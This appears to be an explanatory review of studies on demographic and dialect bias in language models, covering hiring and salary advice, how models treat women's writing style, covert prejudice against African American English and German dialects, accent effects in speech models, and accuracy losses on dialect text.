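| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

People matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. The results for low-paid jobs were similar, with estimated chances of 84.8% and 13.8% under the two severe conditions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), a news article about the experiment, concludes that people may notice the bias but that noticing it isn't enough to cancel it.

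Distrusting the system's recommendations gave participants limited protection from being swayed by them. When the system recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor shifted their choices strongly towards those candidates. Taking an Implicit Association Test before the task appeared to increase, by about 13%, the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant.

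The experiment probably exaggerates how readily an experienced recruiter would follow the model's recommendations. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so following a recommendation didn't mean choosing a worse candidate, and the participants, recruited online and paid $8.65 each, had no stake in the result. A recruiter who knows the job may overrule a poor suggestion. But real screening often involves similar candidates and little time, and under those conditions a small bias in a model determines who gets an interview.

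### Salary advice for the user

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested what salary models advise a user to ask for when opening a negotiation in Denver. Each prompt named one of five fields and a junior or senior post, and some also gave the user's sex, ethnicity or a status such as migrant or refugee. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus each question 30 times.

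In 111 of 400 comparisons, the models gave two groups significantly different advice. Chance alone would produce about 20 such results at the usual 5% threshold. When the advice differed by sex, the models often suggested substantially lower figures to women. They also tended to suggest higher figures to expatriates and lower ones to refugees, although both groups have moved to another country.

The same study found that the results depended heavily on the task. When the researchers told a model that it was a man, a woman or a member of another group, its scores on a knowledge test hardly changed. When a user stated their sex and asked whether an answer was correct, every significant difference was in how much more often the models accepted women's answers, even wrong ones. The researchers would not have found this leniency or the lower salary advice from a knowledge test alone.

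In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) repeated the salary test with newer models and many more questions. In 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, in which the user stated their sex, age and occupation, men received targets that were $2,408 higher on average. They also sent 80,000 requests to four models, signalling sex only through a first name and matching pronouns. All four set higher targets for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

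Gao and colleagues also included three of these models in their hiring test. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant sex gap in callbacks, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. But when giving salary advice, all three suggested higher pay for men. A company that checks only whether its model calls back men and women equally would not find out whether the model's salary advice is biased.

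The models also advised women and men to ask for different things. Born and colleagues had them rank 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking were 2.32 times as great for women as for men for remote or hybrid work, and 2.26 times as great for parental leave. The models gave more weight to company shares, relocation help and severance pay for men. In the open-ended answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were for women.

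To check whether these differences followed a stereotype, the researchers asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more strongly respondents associated a term with caregivers, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women (correlation 0.71).

The prompts said nothing about children, family or preferences, so the models had only the name or stated sex to go on. Their advice could be defended as personal, since more women than men may want flexible hours, but it would be worse for a man with a new baby or a woman who wanted shares in the company. The salary targets are harder to defend, because a preference for flexible work is not a reason to request less money. If a model suggests a lower salary because it predicts that employers will offer women less, a woman who follows the advice helps to make that prediction true.

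The cost depends on whether employers pay what people request. If a lower target reduced starting pay by $5,000, and pay rose by 3% a year, the worker would lose about $57,000 over ten years. Born and colleagues did not follow real negotiations, so nobody yet knows how much the difference in advice affects pay. Their larger test also used only names typical of white Americans.

### Women's language and simpler replies

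A user can signal sex without giving a name. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University, tested ways of writing that earlier research had found to be more common among women. These include hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely".

Researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once in a style associated with women and once in a style associated with men. For example, "Write a cover letter" might become "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter?" They then gave both versions to GPT-4 and to smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

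The women's style generally led to less formal replies with shorter words and an easier reading level, though results varied by model and type of document. GPT-4's emails had an average formality score of 60.2 for the women's style and 63.1 for the men's. The replies did not differ significantly in politeness or in how authoritative they sounded.

The rewritten prompts may exaggerate the effect. The women's versions of the email requests contained nine hedges on average. On a five-point scale, people rated the realism of the women's versions at 3.35, the men's at 4.33 and real requests at 4.37. In one published example, a prompt that began "Let's compose an email together" received a reply that opened with friendly conversation before the email. If the researchers scored the whole reply, that opening would make the reply look less formal even if the email were not.

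A model might also copy the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field compared each measure in the prompt with the same measure in the reply, and found that the prompt predicted at most 34% of the variation between replies. That does not rule out copying, because replies differ mainly by task, and the figure could be low even if copying caused the entire difference between the two styles. In a separate test, the replies' own hedges, tag questions and similar features explained only part of the difference, which is better evidence that something else was involved.

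The researchers then told the model to sign each message with a typical man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect, while the writing style mattered as much as before. This suggests that the models responded to the wording rather than to a guess about the user's sex. If women use the wording that leads to simpler replies more often than men do, they would still receive such replies more often. A test that changes only the user's name, as OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* does, would not detect this difference.

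Simpler writing is not necessarily worse, and many readers would prefer it in an email. The study has little evidence on whether it makes the sender look less capable. Van Koevering says in a trade-press report, *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), that an AI judge chose the replies to the men's style "most of the time" when asked which seemed more competent and authoritative. The paper's own counts support this less strongly. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of replies, none of them emails, and judged the writer of the men's-style reply more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women's-style reply more competent in 11, with 67 ties.

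## Do models judge people by their dialect or accent?

Most of the résumé tests signalled race through names, and recent models usually treated Black and White names alike or slightly favoured Black names. Dialect tests show more bias. Language models up to GPT-4 linked African American English (AAE) with laziness, ignorance and crime, although they described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that newer models still judge speakers of AAE and of German dialects more harshly than speakers of the standard language. Results for accents in recorded speech depend more on the model and the task.

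People also judge each other by dialect and accent. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes telephone tests in which white and minority callers asked landlords for an appointment to view a rental property. The landlords only heard the callers' voices, but they turned minority callers away far more often. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in Standard American English (SAE).

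### The matched guise test

Linguists have measured attitudes toward ways of speaking since the 1960s with the matched guise test. Listeners hear the same content in two languages, dialects or accents and describe each speaker. In the strictest version, one person records both, so listeners can't simply be reacting to a more pleasant voice. If they call the speaker less intelligent in one recording, the likely reason is the way of speaking.

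Hofmann and colleagues turned this into a test for language models in a 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation, and put them into prompts that didn't mention race, such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be'. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective on a list as the next word.

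The score for an adjective *x* is the average log ratio of its probability after the AAE text and after the SAE text:

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) · Σ log( p(*x* | AAE text *i*) / p(*x* | SAE text *i*) )

Here *n* is the number of pairs. A positive score means the word is more likely after AAE than after SAE, and a negative score means the opposite.

Suppose there are three pairs of texts and the adjective is "lazy". In the first pair, the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the AAE text and 0.1% after the SAE text, a ratio of 4. In the second, the probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1. In the third, the probability is half as high after the AAE text as after the SAE text, so the ratio is 0.5. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.39, 0 and −0.69, and their average is 0.23. That corresponds to a ratio of about 1.26, so "lazy" is on average about 26% more likely after the AAE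 text.

The score compares probabilities regardless of their size. The model in this example would hardly ever write "lazy" about either speaker, so someone who read only its answers might not notice a difference. But a program that ranks people by such probabilities would put the AAE speakers lower.

Small changes in a prompt can have unpredictable effects, so Hofmann and colleagues used several wordings. They also repeated the test with AAE and SAE tweets by different people on different topics. This comparison is less controlled but more realistic, and it gave broadly the same results.

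### Results up to GPT-4

The study is now mostly out of date as a guide to particular products. It covered 12 versions of five models. The newest was GPT-4, from 2023, and the others included GPT-2, which nobody would use as an assistant today. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-4's probabilities, so the researchers often could not compute the score for every word.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. Other psychologists repeated the surveys in 2012. The table lists the five adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans or to AAE.

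| Source | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, given only the dialect | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, given only the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

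The adjectives that the models linked with AAE overlapped most with those from the 1933 survey and least with those from the 2012 survey. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is inexact because people in the surveys described a named group, while the models' adjectives were those that became more likely when the dialect changed. Such a ranking always has a top five, even if the differences are small. It is also hard to see how the grammar of a tweet about a bad dream could make "musical" or "religious" much more likely. People's ratings of the same tweets would have been a better comparison.

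The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, which means an occupation was about 4.5% less likely after AAE. The drop was largest for jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian were among the occupations with the strongest links to AAE. Unfamiliar text could lower the average score by spreading the model's probability over more words, but that would lower every occupation alike, so it wouldn't explain these differences. The strength of a job's link with AAE explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige.

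In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant, written in AAE or SAE. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" in 68.7% of cases with AAE and 62.1% with SAE. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE. The conviction rate was thus about a tenth higher with AAE, and the death sentence rate about a fifth higher. Every model that could be tested showed both differences, except the smaller T5 model, which did not show the one for death sentences.

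Courts don't decide cases this way, but that doesn't justify the difference between AAE and SAE. The models had to choose one of two words, even though a tweet is not evidence of a crime and the right answer was that nobody could tell. A real file would contain witness statements and much else, which might reduce the effect of dialect, as longer résumés usually reduced the effect of a name.

### Why training on feedback did not help

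Larger models predicted African American English (AAE) text better than smaller ones, so they had presumably learned more about the dialect. They also showed less overt prejudice against African Americans but more covert prejudice against speakers of AAE.

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They scored each model's stereotypes using people's ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. The average for overt stereotypes about African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for covert stereotypes, those associated with their dialect, moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap between the two grew from 0.93 to 2.08 points, almost entirely because the overt stereotypes became more favourable.

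The preprint's discussion goes further and describes models trained on human feedback as showing stronger covert prejudice. This comparison doesn't support that claim, because the strength of the covert stereotypes did not change significantly. It also covers only two models, which may differ in ways other than the feedback.

Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers and raters recognize open racism and remove it, while nobody filters for covert racism. The web contains plenty of material from which models could learn covert racism, including parodies of AAE written to mock its speakers. This fits Deas and colleagues' finding that about half of the texts with AAE features in C4 were probably not written by native speakers. But neither group trained a model with and without the parodies, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

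Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard writing could explain the results. They also tested eight features of AAE separately, including "ain't", "finna" for something about to happen, and the omission of "is" or "are". Each feature evoked the stereotypes, though to very different degrees, and texts with more of the features evoked them more strongly.

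### Naming a dialect and using it

Models treated speakers of German dialects unfairly when the prompt named the group, contrary to what the previous study might suggest. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and nine open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

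Every prompt described two writers. One version gave only a label for each, for example that Writer A "writes in standard German" and Writer B "writes in Alemannic German dialect", or the other way round. The other version gave a passage by each writer and no labels. The passages came from 350 articles in the dialect editions of Wikipedia, 50 for each variety, and their translations into standard German.

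In the first task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers, five for a trait such as "uneducated" and five for its opposite. Bui and colleagues scored the lists from −1 to 1 with the formula that Bai and colleagues had used for names. In the second task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as which one to send to a recruiter for psychiatrists and which to a recruiter for farmworkers. A stereotyped choice counted as 1 and the reverse as −1, so an average of 0.5 means that 75% of choices followed the stereotype.

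All ten models showed significant bias against dialect writers in both tasks, whether the prompt named the dialect or only used it, and the bias was larger when the prompt named it. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, linked dialect writers with adjectives for poor education and consistently gave them jobs that require less education. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects*, a press release about the study, adds that within a model family, larger models were more biased, as Hofmann and colleagues had found for AAE.

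Friendliness was the only positive trait in the study, and Germans tend to associate it with dialect speakers. The models described dialect speakers as unfriendly when assigning adjectives, but matched the human stereotype when choosing who should welcome a "chatty" new colleague and who should welcome a "distant" one. Perhaps the adjective task partly measures a general tendency to pair dialect with the worse-sounding word, whatever that word means.

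Some scores above zero are also worse than others. One trait was "rural", and dialect speakers do live in the countryside more often than other Germans. A model that suggests open fields to the dialect writer and skyscrapers to the other is guessing poorly about two individuals, but the guess has some statistical basis, unlike the association of dialect with "careless".

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), a later American study, also found that labels increased bias, this time against AAE. Both papers present their result as the reverse of Hofmann and colleagues' finding. The three results do not contradict each other, however, because the studies did not all label the same thing.

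| Study | Weaker bias | Stronger bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Prompt names African Americans | Prompt contains AAE, without a label |
| Bui and colleagues | Prompt contains dialect, without a label | Prompt names the dialect, without a text |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Prompt contains AAE, without a label | Prompt contains AAE and names it |

Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, but they have had less reason to do the same for a label like "Alemannic German dialect". A model that has learned to avoid insults when a race is named may not do so when a dialect is named. The German passages also contained evidence of education that the label alone lacks, since someone who writes an encyclopaedia article in Bavarian is probably not uneducated. Bui and colleagues did not test either explanation.

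### One at a time or side by side

Some of the résumé studies ranked applicants and others assessed them one at a time, so they did not show how much the format of a judgement matters. Kondapally and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, tested both formats on the 2,019 pairs of tweets from the earlier work, using the same three models for each: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI. All three had gone through later training intended to discourage racist text.

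The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, stupidity, politeness and rudeness. Each prompt contained either a single tweet or the AAE and SAE versions together, in which case the models rated both. The researchers ran every prompt five times and kept the most common rating.

The SAE tweets scored higher on positive traits and the AAE tweets scored higher on negative ones, whether the model received them separately or together. The gap was larger when it received them together, and larger still when the prompt labelled the dialects. A test that presents one text at a time may therefore understate the bias of a system that ranks people. In other versions of Llama, side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the covert bias.

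A coarse scale may be part of the reason. Suppose a model's internal estimate of politeness is 3.4 for one tweet and 2.8 for the other. If the model rates the tweets separately, both estimates round to 3, but if it rates them together, it might give a 4 and a 3 to rank one above the other. Kondapally and colleagues partly allowed for this with a second measure, which uses the probability of each rating and can detect a difference even when the final ratings are equal.

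The format may also draw attention to dialect, because the two versions of a tweet differ in little else. Real job applications also differ in content. Kondapally and colleagues are right that ranking is closer to how companies use models, but their pairs probably make dialect more prominent than it would be in a pile of applications.

They also tried to remove the bias with what they call counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trained a model to give the AAE version of a tweet the same rating it had given the SAE version. When the retrained model saw one tweet at a time, the average gap shrank for some traits, including sophistication. When it saw both versions together, the improvement did not hold consistently, perhaps because the fine-tuning used ratings of single tweets rather than comparisons.

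### Race or prestige?

A model that rates AAE lower than SAE could be reacting to the race of its speakers or to the dialect's low prestige, and comparing only those two dialects can't separate the explanations. German dialects show that prestige can matter where race is not involved. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, of Dalhousie University in Canada, also addressed the question by adding two varieties from Nigeria to the comparison.

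Their paper won a best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2026, and Smith (2026) interviews them about it in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. They gave ten open models the same sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Schools, officials and newspapers use Nigerian Standard English, and Pidgin has much less prestige, but most speakers of both are Black. Both Nigerian varieties should do badly if race alone drove the judgements. If prestige alone did, Nigerian Standard English should do nearly as well as SAE, and Pidgin and AAE should do worse.

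Researchers tested for bias in housing, where people have long faced discrimination because of how they sound. They had the models judge a speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they measured how strongly each model relied on words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "corrupt". They found that models attach different stereotypes to different varieties of English.

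The study's more than half a million scores are not all independent evidence, because they come from only 260 groups of sentences and ten models. With four varieties and three housing decisions, that makes 31,200 combinations, with an average of about 16 scores each. If a few of the sentences are unusual, the large number of scores won't correct for them.

The Nigerian varieties can also suggest that the speaker is a foreigner, and a model might treat an immigrant tenant differently from an American one of the same race and education. Even a clear difference in how a model treats Nigerian Standard English and SAE would therefore need further tests before anyone could attribute it to race.

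Some evidence suggests that a dialect's prestige in its own country gives it only limited protection from bias in models. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba had GPT-4 rate the professionalism of news texts in Nigerian English and in a more international standard. GPT-4 gave the Nigerian versions lower scores and described local features as informal or wrong, although educated Nigerians and the national media use them. The test covered only four texts, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

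Abdullah told Smith that the bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, not in its final text, so ordinary testing will miss it. That is a good reason to measure probabilities, but at least some of the bias does reach the output. Bui and colleagues found bias in the written answers they scored, and Kondapally and colleagues found gaps in the ratings that models gave.

### Do the paired texts mean the same?

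Orji told Dalhousie News that because the four versions mean the same, any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". This holds only if the translations are exact, which is difficult. In AAE, "she be late" means that she is usually late, while "she late" means that she is late now. A translator who renders both as "she is late" loses the habitual meaning of the first. A model that then rates the AAE speaker's friend as less reliable is responding correctly to a difference in content.

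The example that Hofmann and colleagues give has a smaller problem of this kind. The AAE tweet contains "cus" and "feelin", while the SAE version has "because" and "feel". Many SAE speakers also write "cus" on Twitter, so the two versions differ in formality as well as dialect, and some of the effect could come from the difference in formality.

Their second comparison helps here because the unmatched SAE tweets were also real and carelessly written. Its weakness is that the two sets of tweets were about different subjects. Since both comparisons gave similar results, neither tidier spelling nor a difference in subject is likely to explain the whole effect. The tests of single features also support this conclusion.

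The AAE texts also may not all be AAE. An automatic classifier had labelled the 2,019 tweets as AAE with 99.9% confidence, but Deas and colleagues found that high scores from such a classifier did not reliably identify AAE on web pages. The classifier is probably more accurate on tweets, since it was trained on them, but the selection could still favour tweets with the most AAE features over ones typical of how most speakers write.

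In the German study, people wrote the dialect texts, while GPT-4o translated them into standard German and a native German speaker checked and corrected the results. To check the meaning as well as the style, that person would have needed to understand all seven varieties, including North Frisian, which most Germans can't read. Machine translation also tends to produce smooth, regular prose, which a model may rate more highly whatever the dialect of the original. The university's press release reports that the bias persisted when the researchers compared dialect with standard German to which they had added artificial errors, so strange spelling alone doesn't explain it.

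When a model writes the dialect side of a comparison, the result may be a caricature. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, show how to check for this. They used interviews and tweets to establish where native speakers use features such as "ain't", then compared that usage with text from three models. Placement matters because a text can contain every feature linguists list for a dialect and still use them where no speaker would. Models may also shift towards standard English as they write, since *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models preferred to continue African American English text in Standard American English.

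It is prudent to test models on both machine-translated and human-written African American English (AAE). In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models on text pairs containing each kind. If a bias appears only in the pairs with machine-translated AAE, the translation is a likely cause.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that language models recognise paired SAE and dialect texts as equivalent in meaning. So if a model judges the dialect version more harshly, the reason is unlikely to be simply that it misunderstood the text, although it could get the general meaning right and still miss a nuance such as the habitual "be".

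### Accents in speech

Some voice assistants turn speech into text and pass the text to a language model, so an accent can affect the model's answer only by causing mistakes in the transcript. Newer models process the sound directly, so an accent can affect the answer even if the model gets every word right.

How much an accent matters depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) uses recordings of real people and measures how far a model's answers differ between accents, not whether any group receives worse ones. On a collection with 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 for requests for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. Advice also scored highest and job reviews lowest on another collection, in which everyone read the same paragraph. Similarly, in tests with names, several models that treated men and women alike in hiring gave them different salary advice.

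The models with the most accent bias on one collection also tended to have the most on the other (a rank correlation of 0.76), and one model, DeSTA, had the highest score on four of the five tasks. A buyer who tests a speech model on a modest set of voices can therefore learn something about its bias on other voices.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared models' replies to the same requests spoken in six accents. The replies were about equally respectful, with 88% of comparisons ending in a tie, but helpfulness varied more. Replies to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of their helpfulness comparisons and lost overall to replies for every other accent. For one model, LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness score was 0.59 points lower for Eastern European speakers than for speakers of Southern British English.

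The evidence that a speaker's accent affects the quality of a model's replies is not strong. A language model picked the best and worst reply in each group, and it rated the reply to the Eastern European speaker worst in 52 of 238 groups. With six accents, chance alone would give about 40, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. If the bias is real, users would have trouble noticing it, because the replies would be polite and only slightly less useful.

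Accent seems to have little effect on how accurately models answer questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to the speaker's accent and sex, but sensitive to the language and the order of the options. In one set of its results, accuracy for American, British and Indian voices stayed within two percentage points, while reversing the options changed it by up to five. Accent may still affect how a model judges the speaker, even when it doesn't affect the accuracy of the answers.

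A model can report an accent that isn't there. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people. With English speech, most of the closed models tested reported a foreign accent when the face was Asian. With Korean speech, the same models rated speakers as more competent when the recording came with a face, and the ratings rose most for White and Black faces. A company would therefore have to test voice and face together for video interviews, since a model that is fair when given only a voice may judge the same voice differently when also given a face.

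## How well do models understand and reproduce dialect?

A model that rated dialect speakers fairly could still serve them badly. Researchers have found that models can misread questions written in dialect, answer them less accurately, and replace dialect with standard English when continuing or editing text. The loss of accuracy varies greatly with the model and the task, while the tendency to switch to standard English is more consistent.

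### The same problems in AAE and SAE

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a test called ReDial for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 Standard American English (SAE) problems in AAE. The problems came from existing tests of programming, logic, mathematics and planning. AAE speakers checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and other people checked that it kept the necessary information. Every problem has a known answer, so nobody has to judge the quality of a reply.

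In late 2024 they gave both versions to 13 models, which on average solved 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. These results show the range:

| Model | Solved in SAE | Solved in AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
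| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9, not significant |

The error rate for o1, the only model in the test trained to reason at length before answering, rose from 10.8% to 13.4% with AAE. That is a rise of only 2.6 percentage points, but it means someone writing in AAE would get about a quarter more wrong answers.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap came from the planning problems, which ask how long a set of tasks will take when some can happen at the same time. Its score on these fell from 78.3% to 31.2% when they were rewritten in African American English (AAE). When told to reason step by step, it solved 66.2% of the AAE versions, so most of them must have contained the information it needed.

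The unfamiliarity of AAE text explains only part of the drop in performance. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE problems until the text was as hard for a model to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models they tested this way still did worse on AAE. Adding AAE grammar by rule also lowered performance less than having people rewrite the problems. The human rewrites contained everyday phrases that no rule would produce, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer". That phrase is vaguer than the original, so looser wording may have caused some of the errors.

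Other errors came from how an instruction was phrased. When a prompt began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name, GPT-4o treated this as a general statement and did not use the name. An automatic test that calls the function by name would then fail the program, even if the code otherwise worked.

Telling a model to first rephrase the question in standard English raised its scores on both versions, but its AAE scores still fell short of the SAE scores it got without rephrasing. The replies also became longer, which would raise the price for customers who pay by the token.

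### The grammar that causes errors

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, investigated which grammatical features lower models' accuracy on dialect. They used a program to convert the questions in three multiple-choice tests into six varieties of English, then gave them to GPT-4o mini and two smaller models. With African American English grammar, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.8% on questions that people had typed into Google, from 97.7% to 97.0% on science questions, and from 71.5% to 69.2% on the knowledge test MMLU.

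Their headline figure, a reduction of up to 20%, is much larger because it counts only questions the model had answered correctly in SAE. By that measure, the small Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points on MMLU when the questions were in Singaporean English. But its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. A model that often guesses will change many answers after any rewording, so this measure reflects unstable answers more than lower accuracy.

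Three constructions accounted for much of the loss in accuracy: "it" in place of "there", as in "it was four of us"; a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "she a doctor"; and "y'all". Where one of these could apply, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss, and for 64 to 85% in AAE, Appalachian English and Southern English. These shares count only questions answered correctly in SAE, so some of the loss may come from rewording in general. Even so, training on a few constructions might help speakers of several dialects.

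More recent models can recognise AAE grammar well when prompted to look for specific features. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had models look for five features, such as the habitual "be", in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 98% of the cases a linguist had marked, and 85% of the cases it reported were correct. With reasoning off, it found 91%, but only 57% of its reports were correct. GPT-4.1 mini found 75%, and 61% of its reports were correct.

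Finding a dialect feature is easier than answering a question that contains it, so these results don't show that newer models have closed the gap in accuracy. But they make it less likely that models fail simply because they don't know the dialect's grammar.

### Two ways to write Nigerian Pidgin

A model can also handle one written form of a language much better than another. About 120 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, also called Naija, which mixes English with other languages and has no standard spelling. Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, compared two ways of writing pidgin. The BBC has published news in West African Pidgin English since 2017, for readers in several countries. Since 2022, volunteers have written a Wikipedia in Naija, with words and spellings closer to everyday speech in Nigeria. "Two persons in the car were injured"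 looks like this in each:

- BBC style: "Two pesin in di car dey injured."
- Wikipedia style: "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto."

The researchers had models translate 500 Wikipedia sentences between English and both forms. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short runs of characters it shared with a human translation. As a baseline, they also measured how closely the English sentences matched the two forms.

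| Text compared with the human version | BBC style | Wikipedia style |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence, not translated | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o's translation from English | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| The same, after five examples | 83.1 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o's translation into English | 83.6 | 68.9 |

GPT-4o scored 74.8 on the BBC form and 51.7 on the Wikipedia form, but most of that gap reflects how close the BBC form is to English rather than how well the model knows it, since the English sentences scored almost the same without any translation. Translation may have brought the BBC form even closer to English, because the BBC versions were translated from English, whereas the Wikipedia sentences were originals.

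The effect of the five examples is better evidence. They raised GPT-4o's score by 8.3 points for the BBC form but by only 3.0 for the Wikipedia form. Even with them, GPT-4o wrote "becos" where the Wikipedia sentence had "bikos". Adelani and colleagues think the cause is the amount of text available online, where one count found about 160,000 sentences in the BBC form and 25,000 in Naija. GPT-4o's translations into English show that it understood more Naija than it could write. But a developer who tested it only on BBC text would overestimate how well it served people who write like the Wikipedia volunteers.

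### Silent correction

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines how models continue a text that a user began in AAE. The researchers took 17,495 tweets from an existing AAE collection and had Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into SAE, then back into AAE to check its meaning. Sixteen translations failed, which left 17,479 sets of three texts. Three native speakers reviewed 2,000 of these sets.

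The researchers then cut each tweet and its SAE version in two. They gave the first part in one variety to six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the probabilities of the AAE and SAE endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole collection, SAE endings were more predictable than AAE ones for all six models, even after an AAE opening.

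The models were less consistent when the prompt told them to choose an ending. After AAE openings, four of them chose the SAE ending between 55.5% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 69.6% (Phi-3) of the time. A version of DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time.

These choices also depended on where the researchers cut the sentences. Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 40.1% of the time with their usual method, but 60.1% of the time with midpoint cuts. The researchers explain that midpoint cuts often left missing or repeated words where an AAE opening met an SAE ending, so a model could reject the SAE ending because the combined sentence was ungrammatical. The comparison of probabilities hardly changed with the cut, so it is the stronger result.

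However, the preference is probably partly for tidier writing, as with Hofmann and colleagues' tweets. One tweet ends "Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", and its SAE version corrects the spelling and capitalization as well as the grammar.

The researchers sorted the tweets into four groups by grammar to see which features of AAE went with the strongest preference for SAE. Every model showed a preference for SAE in all four groups. The preference was strongest for sentence-level constructions, especially negative concord, in which two or more negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". The groups contained different tweets, so grammar may not be the only cause of the differences between them. A more direct test would compare the same tweets with and without the double negative.

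The study also found that dialect can change how a model interprets a text. The researchers had each model label posts as positive, negative or neutral, and kept only the posts where the original and back-translated AAE versions got the same label. Gemma 3 gave the SAE version a different label for 13% of these posts, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 48%. Llama's result is hard to interpret because the model often changed its label even between two AAE versions of the same post.

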